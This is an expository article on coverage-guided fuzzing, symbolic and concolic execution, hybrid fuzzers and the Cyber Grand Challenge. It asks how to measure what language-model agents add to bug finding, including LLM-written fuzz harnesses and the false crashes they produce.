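# What language model agents add beyond coverage-guided fuzzing and symbolic execution

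## How fuzzing and symbolic execution search a program

A fuzzer tests a program by running it on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. Researchers first used fuzzing on Unix command-line utilities, and it has become a standard automatic way to find memory errors in C and C++ code. Symbolic execution, which dates from the mid-1970s, runs a program on unknowns in place of concrete values, collects the conditions that lead down each path through the code, and passes them to a solver, which finds an input that meets them. In the last few years, people have also begun to use agents, which are language models that work in a loop, reading code, running tools and acting on the results. Agents now find bugs in widely used software, often with the help of a fuzzer, so it is hard to tell which of their results come from reading and reasoning about the code and which a fuzzer or solver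 would have reached alone. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the older tools can and cannot do.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Much of the software worth testing is library code, such as functions that decode an image or parse a message, which runs only when another program calls it. Before a fuzzer can test such code, somebody has to write a harness (often called a "fuzz target"), a short function that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the part of the library under test. The documentation for *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compilers, lists several requirements for a harness. The fuzzer calls the harness repeatedly inside one process, so the harness must handle empty, huge and malformed inputs without shutting the process down. It should do the same thing each time it gets the same bytes, since otherwise the effect of a change to the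 input is unclear. It should also be fast and narrow, so a library that parses several formats should have a separate harness for each.

The fuzzer starts from seeds, sample inputs that a person has usually collected. For a graphics library, these might be a few dozen small image files. The fuzzer picks a seed, makes a random change to it (flips a bit, overwrites or deletes a byte, or splices in a piece of another seed), and runs the harness on the result. If the run reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the seeds. Otherwise, it discards the input. Then it repeats the process.

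To make this possible, the compiler inserts small counters throughout the program that record which code each run passes through. This record is called coverage, and fuzzers differ in what they include in it. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the fuzzer behind much of the research of the 2010s, records each jump from one straight stretch of instructions to the next and keeps a rough count of how often a loop ran. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) explains that AFL sorts these counts into bins of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that a loop that runs a thousand times adds about ten seeds instead of a thousand.

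A fuzzer has no model of what the program is for, but it makes up for that with speed. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, generated about 10 trillion inputs a day, according to a figure cited in *QSYM* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

A fuzzer also needs a way to tell that a run has failed. Crashes are easy to notice, but many memory errors in C do not cause one. For example, a program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer usually gets the adjacent value and keeps running. Sanitizers are checks that the compiler builds into the program to stop the run when such an error occurs, so the fuzzer only has to detect that a run stopped early. AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes outside the memory a program may use, MemorySanitizer catches the use of uninitialized memory, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations whose result the C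 language leaves undefined, such as a signed addition that overflows.

### Symbolic and concolic execution

*A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) explains symbolic execution with a small function of two integers, a and b. The function sets x to 1 and y to 0. If a is not zero, it sets y to x + 3 and then, if b is zero, sets x to 2(a + b). At the end it asserts that x and y differ. There are 2^64 pairs of 32-bit integers, and random testing will almost certainly never make the assertion fail.

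A symbolic execution engine runs the function with a and b left unknown. At each point it holds the next statement, a table of what every variable equals in terms of the unknowns, and a path constraint, which is the list of conditions that the unknowns must meet for execution to have come this way. An assignment changes the table. A branch splits the state in two, and each copy adds its own side of the condition to its path constraint. For this function the engine ends up with three paths:

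- a = 0, where x − y = 1 and the assertion holds;
- a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0, where x − y = 1 − 4 = −3 and it holds again;
- a ≠ 0 and b = 0, where x − y = 2(a + b) − 4.

The difference can be zero only on the last path, so the engine gives a solver the constraints 2(a + b) − 4 = 0, a ≠ 0 and b = 0. The solver returns a = 2, b = 0. The engine has also shown that the other two paths are safe for every input that follows them, which no amount of testing could show.

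Symbolic execution struggles on real programs because they have too many paths. Every branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths, so thirty such branches in a row can give more than a billion, and a loop adds branches with each iteration. Stephens and colleagues give a program of a few lines that counts how many of 100 input characters are the letter B and fails when the count is exactly 25. Each character splits every state, which makes 2^100 states, about 10^30. A fuzzer has much less trouble here because it evaluates an input by how often the comparison succeeded, regardless of where the Bs are. A symbolic execution engine can limit the number of states by merging the two states after each comparison into one whose formula covers both cases, but the solver then has to handle longer formulas.

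Solvers can handle complex combinations of constraints over hundreds of variables, but non-linear arithmetic, such as multiplying two unknowns, slows them badly. *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, a 2025 survey, still ranks constraint solving as the largest bottleneck on large programs, and treats path explosion as a problem that engineers manage but have not solved. The engine also needs a model of what each call to the operating system or an outside library does.

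Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") avoids part of this. The engine runs the program on one real input and records the path constraint. It then negates one condition in that constraint and uses the solver to find an input that goes the other way. With a = 1, b = 1, the function above takes the branch where b is not zero and passes its assertion. Negating that branch condition gives a = 1, b = 0, which leads down the third path, where the engine can also negate the assertion. The engine spends less time in the solver because a real run has already shown that the path is possible. When it reaches code it cannot trace, it can use the concrete values instead.

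That fallback makes the engine less accurate. If an untraced library function changes a value, the engine's record is wrong and the new input may not follow the predicted path. Baldoni and colleagues cite rates above 60% for such divergences in early work on SAGE, Microsoft's concolic tool. The method was still useful in practice. Microsoft has run symbolic execution tools around the clock on many of its applications since 2008. According to the same survey, these tools found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7, and other program analyses and blackbox testing had missed all the bugs in that 30%.

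### A program that fails on four bytes

Stephens and colleagues use a standard example to compare fuzzing and symbolic execution: a program that reads four bytes and fails only if they equal one fixed value.

Blind guessing has a 1 in 2^32 chance of success on each try, so it needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. At 10,000 runs a second, that takes just under five days. Plain coverage feedback does not help, because every wrong guess takes the same path through the program, which gives the fuzzer no basis for choosing one guess over another.

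Now suppose the program compares the bytes one at a time, each in its own branch. A guess with the right first byte reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and builds on it. Each byte takes 256 tries on average, so all four take 1,024, or about a tenth of a second at the same speed. This assumes that the fuzzer always changes the right byte, which a real one cannot guarantee. In a run described in LLVM's documentation, the fuzzer solved a three-byte version of the program after roughly 1,800 tries, compared with 768 in the ideal case and nearly 17 million for blind guessing.

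Modern fuzzers can get a similar signal even when the program compares all four bytes in a single instruction. The compiler adds code that reads both values being compared, and the fuzzer treats a change in the number of differing bits as new coverage. LLVM's developers warn that this can halve the fuzzer's speed and make it store several times as many seeds.

For a symbolic or concolic engine the whole problem is one equation, and the solver returns the answer at once.

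Good tools had little trouble with comparisons against a fixed value, or "magic number", well before language models arrived. If OSS-Fuzz had run all 10 trillion of its daily inputs on this program, blind guessing would have found the four-byte value in about 37 seconds. An eight-byte value would have taken about 5,000 years to guess, but a solver would have found either value about as easily.

Both methods would struggle if the program ran the same code only when a cryptographic hash of the first 32 bytes of its input equaled a stored value. Such hashes are designed to give unrelated results for inputs that differ by one bit, so a near miss gives a fuzzer no information to build on. The solver receives a formula containing every step of the hash, which designers of hash functions aim to make infeasible to invert. Concolic execution can often solve simple checksums, and Stephens and colleagues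 say it can solve "certain hash functions". Yun and colleagues are less hopeful about cryptographic and compression code in general. They describe an engine that enters a decompression routine in the Unix program *file* and keeps computing constraints there, so it never reaches the code behind it.

Practitioners remove such checks for fuzzing. The PNG image format, for example, has a checksum for every chunk of a file, and LLVM's developers recommend a special build, used only for fuzzing, that leaves such obstacles out. An earlier research tool, TaintScope, found and removed checksum code automatically, but people then had to separate the real crashes from those that the removal had made possible.

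### Hybrid fuzzers before language models

Each method is weak roughly where the other is strong, so researchers combined them. A hybrid fuzzer uses a second method to supply inputs when fuzzing gets stuck, and for most of the 2010s that method was concolic execution.

Driller is the best-known early example of combining fuzzing with concolic execution. The Driller paper distinguishes general input, such as a user's name, where many values are valid, from specific input, such as a command word, where only a few are. Checks on specific input divide a program into compartments. A fuzzer explores a compartment well but rarely passes the check that leads to the next. Driller runs AFL until a set number of mutations have reached nothing new. The concolic engine then traces the program on each input AFL has kept, looks for a branch that no input has taken, solves for an input that takes it, and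 passes that input to AFL. Because the engine follows paths that AFL has already found, it avoids the full path explosion.

Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a government contest described below, with up to 24 hours for each program. AFL alone crashed 68 programs, and a symbolic execution engine alone crashed 16. Driller crashed 77, including six that neither of the others crashed.

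AFL failed to crash 58 of the programs. On 17 of them it kept finding inputs that reached new code, but none caused a crash. On the other 41 it got stuck, and the concolic engine found a way forward in only 13. In those 13 programs, AFL's first run had covered about 28% of all the code transitions reached in the experiment. The few inputs that the concolic engine solved for added 15%, and the fuzzing that built on them added the remaining 57%.

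All 126 programs were purpose-built. When Heiko Eißfeldt (2016) posted the paper to AFL's mailing list under the heading *'Driller' tool uses AFL*, Michal Zalewski, AFL's author, called the approach viable but added that new bugs in real, well-fuzzed code are stronger evidence for any tool. Driller would have struggled to find such bugs. Yun and colleagues later ran it on 11 real programs, and its engine could not handle five of them because it lacked working models of the system calls they made. On such software, it produced fewer than ten test cases on average in half an hour. They traced much of the slowness to the way the engine executes instructions. With no branching or solving to do, angr, Driller's engine, ran a small hashing program more than 321,000 times slower than the processor would.

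QSYM runs most instructions directly on the processor and emulates only those that touch unknown values. It also gives up exactness by solving only part of a path constraint when the full constraint has no solution or takes too long to solve. The fuzzer then checks, with very little computation, whether the resulting input is useful. In three hours on a single workstation, QSYM found 13 new bugs in eight programs that AFL or OSS-Fuzz had already tested heavily, including the video library ffmpeg and the image library OpenJPEG.

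A bug that years of ordinary fuzzing have missed may still be within reach of a better search tool, as QSYM showed in 2018 without a language model. Anyone claiming that an agent beat fuzzers therefore has to specify which fuzzers and what help they had.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge tested these methods in public. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced it in 2013 as a contest between cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities fully automatically. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *CGC* page, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For almost ten hours, their systems attacked and defended software that nobody had analysed before. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, came first, followed by Xandra from the team TECHx and Mechanical Phish from Shellphish of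 Santa Barbara (DARPA, 2016).

Mechanical Phish, Xandra and Mayhem all combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, write that almost every competitor used symbolic execution, and that their own system had AFL at its core, with a solver to assist it. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that Xandra paired AFL with an in-house symbolic engine, and counts at least three other teams that used AFL. In ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, an engineer on the Mayhem team instead describes the symbolic executor as that system's core.

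The contest was easier for these tools than ordinary software is. DARPA ran the programs on its own operating system, which had seven system calls where Linux has more than 300, and this removed most of the work of modelling the environment. Every program was complete and ready to run, so nobody had to write a harness. In the qualifying round, any crash counted as a find. The systems still had to reach and trigger faults in programs designed to make both difficult, and under these conditions they did so without human help. The successor contest of 2023–2025 used real open-source projects and gave the contestants harnesses (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

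### What every bug search needs

Any search for a bug needs four things: an entry point for inputs, an input that reaches the faulty code, an input that triggers the fault once there, and an oracle that detects the failure. Fuzzing and symbolic execution handle some of these much better than others.

Fuzzing and symbolic execution both leave the entry point for people to choose. Writing fuzzing harnesses is manual work that differs from project to project, and in 2023 Google wrote on its security blog that it was one of the few steps in fuzzing nobody had automated. At the time, OSS-Fuzz served more than 1,000 projects but covered only about 30% of a project's code on average. Google's engineers expected additional harnesses to help more than any other change, and they were already trying to write them with language models. Symbolic execution can start at a single function inside a program,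 with all its arguments unknown, but it may then report failures that no caller could cause.

The tools are best at reaching code, but they rely on people to collect the seeds, list the keywords of an input language and compile the program without its checksum checks. Yun and colleagues measured how much seeds matter when testing *libpng*, the standard library for PNG images. Given one meaningless text file to start from, AFL made little progress in six hours, because the library checks the file header first. QSYM solved for the header and covered more than 20% of the code, slightly more than AFL did with a fifth of the project's 141 sample images. It also constructed a type of image chunk that none of the 141 samples contained.

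The tools come with general-purpose oracles that detect crashes, sanitizer errors, and runs that take too long or use too much memory. A person has to supply any rule specific to the program, usually as an assertion in the code or the harness. Without such a rule, a fuzzer won't report a login function that lets the wrong user in and returns normally.

Triggering the fault is the easiest requirement to overlook, because a coverage report can make a line that has run look like a line that has been checked. Suppose a line copies a name into a 64-byte buffer. A name of ten characters runs the line, so the report marks it as covered, but only a name too long for the buffer causes the overflow. A name of forty characters is closer to the fault but runs no new code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer may well discard it. AFL also keeps rough loop counts, so it may keep the longer name if the copying happens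 in a loop it can observe. The paper on Dowser, a tool for finding buffer overflows, argues that a search aiming to cover as much unique code as possible will struggle to trigger bugs that need the same code to run many times.

Symbolic execution does better on this point because, on each path it follows, it can use the solver to check whether any value would break the rule. But the same line usually lies on many paths, and the engine will have followed only some of them.

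The clearest evidence of the gap comes from the 17 programs, each with a planted bug, on which AFL kept advancing for up to a day without a crash. By the same reasoning, Google's figure of 30% is an upper limit on what fuzzing had examined. About 70% of the average project never ran under the fuzzer, and OSS-Fuzz had tested the rest only with the values its inputs happened to contain.

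## What would count as a new capability

When an agent finds a bug in code that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years, the agent may have understood something about the code that no fuzzer could use. But the fuzzer may instead have lacked a harness for that code or needed more running time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare what each method finds under stated conditions.

### Overlap, addition and combined gain

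One version of a program can be searched in three ways. Fuzzers and symbolic execution tools, given a fixed compute budget, find a set of bugs, C. An agent with its own budget finds a set A. It can read the code and run the program on inputs it writes, but it cannot start a fuzzer or a solver. The agent and the classical tools, working together, find a set T. All three searches start from the same harnesses, seeds and documentation.

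- The overlap is the set of bugs in both A and C.
- The agent's addition is the set of bugs in A but not in C.
- The combined gain is the set of bugs in T that are in neither A nor C.

*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Gondar, a system that runs agents alongside Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java. On a benchmark of 54 vulnerabilities, the combination found seven that neither Jazzer nor the agents found alone. Sometimes a model got past a check that had stopped the fuzzer. In other cases it wrote an input that was almost right, and the fuzzer's rapid mutations turned it into one that worked.

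What the agent adds depends on which tools are in C. *FunFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer that uses a language model to test compilers. In 24 hours on GCC, it found many failures that two other fuzzers, Fuzz4All and Kitten, missed. But Fuzz4All also uses a language model, so beating it shows a better way to use models and doesn't show what models add to classical tools.

Two methods can also find different bugs by chance. *ToFu* (2026) describes a fuzzer, partly guided by a language model, that tests servers providing tools to such models. Three runs on 273 servers reused the same model output, so only the fuzzer's random choices differed. The runs found 436, 428 and 427 bugs, but only 342 bugs turned up in all three. Any two runs had 75–81% of their combined bugs in common, so each found roughly 45 to 65 that the other missed. Comparing single runs could therefore make a tool appear to add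 that many bugs over an exact copy of itself. Repeated runs avoid this problem because they show how often each method finds each bug.

### What more computing buys

C also grows with its budget. To study how fast, Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran AFL and libFuzzer on almost three hundred open-source programs for more than four CPU-years in total and recorded when each run reached new code or crashed. They simulated a fuzzer with 2^x machines by dividing every recorded time by 2^x, which treats the cluster as one faster machine whose parts share every discovery without overhead.

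Finding the same bugs again gets faster in proportion to the number of machines. For the 263 programs that Böhme and Falk took from OSS-Fuzz, one machine needed almost six hours to make 166 runs crash, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. The way they scaled the data more or less guarantees this proportional speedup.

Finding new bugs at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines, because each doubling of the machines added about the same number of crashes. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 98% of the variation. Some programs gained less from extra machines. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

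Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a probability model. Let p_i be the chance that one random input triggers bug i. After n inputs, the expected number of bugs found is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all bugs. Each term stays near 0 until n gets close to 1/p_i, then rises quickly towards 1.

Suppose a program has four bugs, triggered by one input in 10^6, 10^8, 10^10 and 10^12. At 10,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer needs on average less than two minutes to find the first, just under three hours for the second, 12 days for the third, and about three years for the fourth. In a day, one machine will probably find two of them. Finding the third within a day takes about 12 machines, and finding all four takes about 1,200.

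The model assumes that bugs vary enormously in how hard they are to find, with a few easy ones and many hard ones. If only one bug is left, doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of finding it, until that chance gets high. The model also assumes that the fuzzer learns nothing as it runs. AFL and libFuzzer do learn, so for them the support for exponential growth in the computing needed comes from the measurements.

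Other measurements are less regular. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that the speedup from well-coordinated parallel fuzzers was greater than the number of machines. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found that many projects had long quiet periods broken by bursts of discoveries. Similarly, Böhme and Falk saw coverage of the XML library libxml2 start to climb faster partway through a three-month run. A fuzzer that has found nothing for a while may therefore still find more bugs.

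### Why a baseline needs a budget

If a fuzzer ran for only an hour, the bugs credited to the agent may be ones the fuzzer would have found in a few more hours. Earlier studies recommend running fuzzers for at least 24 hours, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). How much the software has already been fuzzed also matters. In *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024), two ordinary fuzzers running on 30 CPUs each found 4,908 bugs in 675 Ubuntu programs in three days, and the count was still rising when they stopped. The study left out programs from OSS-Fuzz because a few more days of fuzzing on one server would probably have found nothing new in them. A long list of new bugs in software that few people have fuzzed is therefore weak evidence of a new capability.

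Even a few additional bugs can be a significant addition. In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google finds no more bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, and finds five more in a month. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find the next five. On software like this, an agent that finds five more bugs on a modest budget has done something that adding machines could hardly achieve. Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to find the same bugs, since a small difference in the number found can reflect a huge difference in the computing needed.

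A practical test is to rerun the baseline with far more computing, perhaps 100 times as much. It should then find the bugs that were slightly out of reach. Those it still misses are either extremely unlikely to be found by a fuzzer or impossible for one to find. Jazzer, for example, triggered eight of the 54 vulnerabilities in Gondar's benchmark, and still only eight with about 17 times the cores and twice the time.

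The agent's budget needs the same treatment. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The agents' results kept improving, but after a certain point no faster than the logarithm of the budget. If bug finding works the same way, a comparison at one budget shows only one point on each of two flattening curves. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) gave agents extra time and money on ten tasks involving business-logic flaws, and seven stayed unsolved. Five of the eight successful attempts finished within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fair comparison also has to control for tools and human help.

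### Four kinds of addition

Böhme and Falk's model also helps classify what agents add. A method can raise n, the number of inputs tried, or p_i, the chance that an input exposes a particular bug. For some bugs p_i is zero, so trying more inputs will never expose them.

**Doing work that people used to do.** A bug in a function without a harness has a p_i of zero until somebody writes a harness. If an agent writes it, an ordinary fuzzer can then find the bug by its usual method, so the agent has saved labour. Programs could do some of this work before language models did. *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019) found twenty times as many bugs with automatically generated harnesses as with a manually written one. Most of these bugs were shallow, meaning that many different inputs would trigger them. To check whether an agent has added anything beyond the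 harness, researchers can give its harness to a plain fuzzer and count what the fuzzer finds as part of C.

When an agent reaches code that a fuzzer cannot, this can be a new ability or just more search, depending on what blocks the fuzzer. If the obstacle is a short fixed value, a solver or a larger budget will get past it. A cryptographic hash is much harder, but sometimes the program contains the answer. Fleischer and colleagues describe a planted vulnerability behind a check that compares a hash of the input with the hash of a phrase in the source code. An agent can read the phrase instead of inverting the hash. But a fuzzer with a keyword list made from the program's own text might also get through, so the baseline should include such a list before anyone calls this a new ability.

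Recognising faults that no oracle flags is the clearest case of a new ability. If a fuzzer generates an input that gives the wrong user access, it will not report the fault, and adding more machines would not change that. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) notes that even effective fuzzers for JavaScript engines struggle with logic bugs that require understanding what the code means. A person could give the fuzzer the missing rule, but someone who knows exactly which rule to write has often done much of the work of finding the bug. That is less often true of someone who writes a harness.

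Finding the same bugs for less money amounts to more search, not a new capability. A method that costs a tenth as much can try ten times as many inputs for the same money, but by the exponential law this finds only a few extra bugs. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model, with one parameter for a tester's initial speed and another for how much harder each new vulnerability is to find than the last. In the model, simple mutational fuzzers stop finding bugs after a few months, while testers that cope better with harder bugs are still finding them ten years later. The modellers chose the parameters, so these results illustrate the difference but do not measure it.

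Agents are also not always cheaper. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* argues that running code costs far less than having agents reason at length about million-line repositories.

### Whether all bug finding is search

One objection is that none of this amounts to a new kind of ability, because finding bugs is all search. Any input that triggers a bug is a finite string of bytes, and a fuzzer that can produce any string will eventually produce that one. Agents seem to search too, by trying an idea, running the program and trying another. Willison (2026) summarizes Thomas Ptacek's explanation for the success of agents as built-in knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* compares the steps an agent takes with static analysis, symbolic execution and fuzzing, and presents automation as the main advantage. On this view, agents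 do the same work as the older tools but need less human effort.

A fuzzer that would eventually try every input may still take too long to find the right one. At the rate of OSS-Fuzz, trying every possible 32-byte string would take about 10^64 days. Coverage feedback makes most real problems far easier than this, but where it gives no help, knowing that the right input exists doesn't make it practical to find.

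The argument also covers the input but not the oracle. An agent may well be searching, but it searches over guesses about what the code does wrong, and each guess can rule out an enormous number of inputs. If "search" includes that, it also includes a human expert reading code, and the word no longer distinguishes between methods.

The objection still holds for many individual bugs. If the only evidence is that an agent found a crash first, a fuzzer may well have found it soon afterward, and only a baseline with a large budget can settle whether it would have.

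### When an agent runs a fuzzer

A different objection is that an agent built on a fuzzer gets credit for the fuzzer's work. ToFu's results are good evidence for this. Without its language model, the tool still found 293 bugs, about two thirds of its usual total. With the model but no starting seeds, it found only 244. Someone who saw only the full system's results could easily have credited the model with most of the bugs.

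But a fuzzer can also get credit for a bug that it might never have found without an agent. *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, Team Atlanta's post about Gondar, explains that the agents pass even their failed attempts to the fuzzer, which may turn a near miss into a working input and then report the bug. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, five of the seven teams passed model-written inputs to fuzzers, and three also passed fuzzers' results to models, according to Zhang and colleagues. *ATLANTIS (2025)*, which describes the winning system, breaks down its results by the module that produced the final input, and warns that this misses the other modules' earlier contributions.

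Ablations give better evidence because they measure what a system loses when a component is removed. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities with its background fuzzer and 35 without it, but took up to twice as long without it, so this fuzzer mostly saved time. The result does not show what the model could do without any fuzzer, because a second fuzzer still tested the places the model had marked as suspicious.

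Even a complete set of ablations cannot show how much credit the agent and the fuzzer each deserve. If either could have found a bug alone, removing one changes nothing, so both appear useless. If the bug needed both, removing either one loses it, so each appears fully responsible for finding it. Seven of the vulnerabilities Gondar found needed both. Such bugs can't be attributed to the agent or the fuzzer alone, so they should be counted separately from bugs only the agent could find and bugs either could find.

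## Test harnesses written by language models

In 2023 Google's OSS-Fuzz team began using language models to write harnesses, while still using an ordinary fuzzer to search for bugs. Since a fuzzer finds these bugs, the question is why no fuzzer had found them earlier.

### How Google's tool works

Google described the first version of its system for writing harnesses with a language model in August 2023. A program called Fuzz Introspector searches a project for code that the existing harnesses barely test and that seems worth testing. A second program gives the model information about the project and asks for a harness that runs this code. If the harness doesn't compile, the second program sends the compiler's errors to the model, which writes a new version. Once the harness compiles, a fuzzer runs it, and the second program measures whether it reaches any new code.

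Google later published the tool as OSS-Fuzz-Gen and gave more of the work to agents. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Purdue University and Google, describes the later design. One agent drafts the harness, and another reads the coverage report and suggests how to reach more code. If the fuzzer reports a crash, a third agent uses a debugger to judge whether the fault is in the library or the harness. A fourth revises the harness. The cycle repeats until the tool finds a genuine bug, coverage stops growing, or a set number of rounds has passed.

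OSS-Fuzz projects usually already have harnesses for their public functions, so the tool mostly targets functions deeper inside the program. This helps it reach untested code but also makes mistakes more likely, because inner functions often rely on their callers to check the data.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

*When Fuzzing Meets LLMs* (2024) reports that Google's first trial covered 31 projects, and that the new harnesses compiled and raised coverage in 14 of them. Google reported gains of 1.5 to 31 percentage points. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, where line coverage rose from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that a person would need at least a day to match the tinyxml2 result by hand, and several years to do the same for every OSS-Fuzz project.

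Another harness from this trial tested a part of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, that no earlier harness had covered. The fuzzer rediscovered a publicly disclosed vulnerability there, CVE-2022-3602. OpenSSL's developers already knew about this bug, so finding it again showed only that the method could work.

By January 2024, Google had tried harnesses written by language models on more than 300 projects and raised coverage in 160 of them, by up to 29 percentage points. Fuzzers running these harnesses also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, in cJSON and libplist, libraries that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years.

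In November 2024, Google reported that test harnesses written by language models had covered more than 370,000 new lines of code across 272 projects, or about 1,400 per project. Google had also reported 26 new vulnerabilities to maintainers. That is a tiny share of the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix in eight years, but the projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours, and at that stage extra machine time finds very little.

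Ecosyste.ms' copy of Google's *oss-fuzz-gen* project page lists 30 bugs, and Amusuo and colleagues gave the same total in October 2025. Some of the harnesses have since become part of open-source projects, according to *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026).

The best-known of these bugs is CVE-2024-9143, an out-of-bounds memory access in OpenSSL's low-level functions for elliptic-curve cryptography. Google believes it had been there for about two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. OpenSSL (2024) rated its severity as low. Very few programs, if any, were exposed, because a program would have to accept unusual curve parameters from an untrusted source, and OpenSSL knew of no protocol that allowed the dangerous values. OpenSSL could not easily rule out that an attacker might run code through the bug, but it did not consider the problem urgent enough for a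 special release.

### What the model contributed

An ordinary fuzzer found all of these bugs, so the model's contribution was to write harnesses that people had not yet written. According to Google's project page, the existing harnesses could not reach any of the 30 bugs. Better human-written harnesses might have reached the same code.

The list supports this reading. Of the 30 bugs, 28 are memory errors, all of which sanitizers catch: 24 out-of-bounds buffer accesses, two uses of freed memory and two uses of uninitialized memory. The other two are a code-execution flaw in a Java project and a regular expression that can take too long to run.

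The cJSON library offers somewhat stronger evidence for the model. People had already written a harness for one of its functions, but a model-written harness for the same function still led to a new vulnerability. Google attributes this to differences in flags and settings, which put the same lines of code into different states that line coverage does not record. The model may have chosen a better setup than the person did, or just a different one. Google did not report how long the old harness would have needed to find the vulnerability, or whether a second human-written harness would have done as well.

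Other programs wrote harnesses before language models did. FUDGE, a Google system, searched existing code for places that call a library and turned them into draft harnesses, which people then corrected. Babić, Bucur and colleagues report in *FUDGE* (2019) that the harnesses led to over 150 bug fixes, five times the number of bugs on the OSS-Fuzz-Gen list. The comparison favors FUDGE because it came years earlier, when more easy bugs presumably remained.

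*FuzzGen* (Ispoglou, Austin and colleagues, 2020) inferred how a library's functions depend on one another and generated harnesses from that. On seven libraries from Debian and Android, it found 17 unpatched vulnerabilities, and its harnesses covered about 55% of the code on average, 6.94% better than manually written ones. *IntelliGen* (2021) reported a generator that matched manually written harnesses on coverage and found 10 more bugs.

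Tools without a language model could therefore match a person on libraries that suited them, but these older generators depended on material that many projects lack. FuzzGen failed without good test cases to learn from, and FUDGE needed both existing code that used the library and people to fix its drafts. Google's harnesses, written by a language model, raised coverage in 272 projects. Amusuo and colleagues put the model cost at about $0.94 per harness, or roughly $14,600 for ten tries at each of 1,555 functions in 336 projects.

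*Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023) compared PromptFuzz, an early system that used a language model, with Hopper, a generator that relies on program analysis and fixed rules. Across 14 libraries, PromptFuzz's harnesses covered 1.63 times as many branches as Hopper and led to 33 genuine new bugs, while Hopper found 5. OSS-Fuzz's human-written harnesses found none, but this is weak evidence about their quality. OSS-Fuzz had already been running such harnesses continuously, so maintainers had probably fixed most of the bugs they could find. Any new harness therefore has an advantage in a count of new bugs, whether a person or a model wrote it.

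### Why a wrong harness gives false crashes

Most library functions require the caller to take certain steps first, such as allocating enough memory or calling a setup function. If a harness skips one of these steps, the library may crash even though its own code is correct. The sanitizer reports where the memory error happened, but not whether the harness or the library caused it.

Amusuo and colleagues give an example from LibRaw, a library for reading camera images. One of its inner functions requires a pointer to a complete image object. The generated harness passed it a random-length block of random bytes, and the function crashed as soon as it tried to use them as an image. If every real caller passes a proper image object, the maintainers learn nothing from the crash.

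*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for the video encoder libaom that let the fuzzer choose between two image formats but always allocated memory for the smaller one. For an image of 16 by 16 pixels, it allocated 384 bytes, while the larger format needs 768. Whenever the fuzzer chose the larger format, the encoder read past the end of the buffer. The sanitizer reported the overflow several calls deep inside the library, so the harness error looked like a library bug.

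It is sometimes unclear whether a crash counts as a bug. A function in the FlatBuffers library reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer is that long. FlatBuffers' own command-line tool checks the length before calling it, so Amusuo and colleagues' agent judged the crash impossible in normal use. Another program might call the function without that check, so whether this is a bug depends on whether the function or its caller is responsible for checking. A similar question applies to CVE-2024-9143, which depends on values that real programs almost never pass in.

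Harnesses written by language models produce many false crashes. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's run on 1,555 functions produced 4,835 crashes, and its own agents attributed about 70% of them to the harness. Another agent checked whether the remaining crashes could happen when the program ran normally, and rejected 57–65% of them. Its judgements were not very reliable: Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 by hand and found only 10 sound, and in three repeated runs on 200 crashes, the agent reached the same conclusion each time for only 68%.

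Lyu and colleagues tested three other tools based on language models on 20 libraries and checked by hand the crashes that each tool had labelled as library bugs. Only 5 of PromptFuzz's 89 were genuine, as were 1 of PromeFuzz's 316 and 4 of ProteusFuzz's 439, compared with 102 of 128 for their own system, FuzzAgent. FuzzAgent inspects the program's memory at the moment of the crash and looks up the rule that applies, so it can catch a mismatch like the one in libaom.

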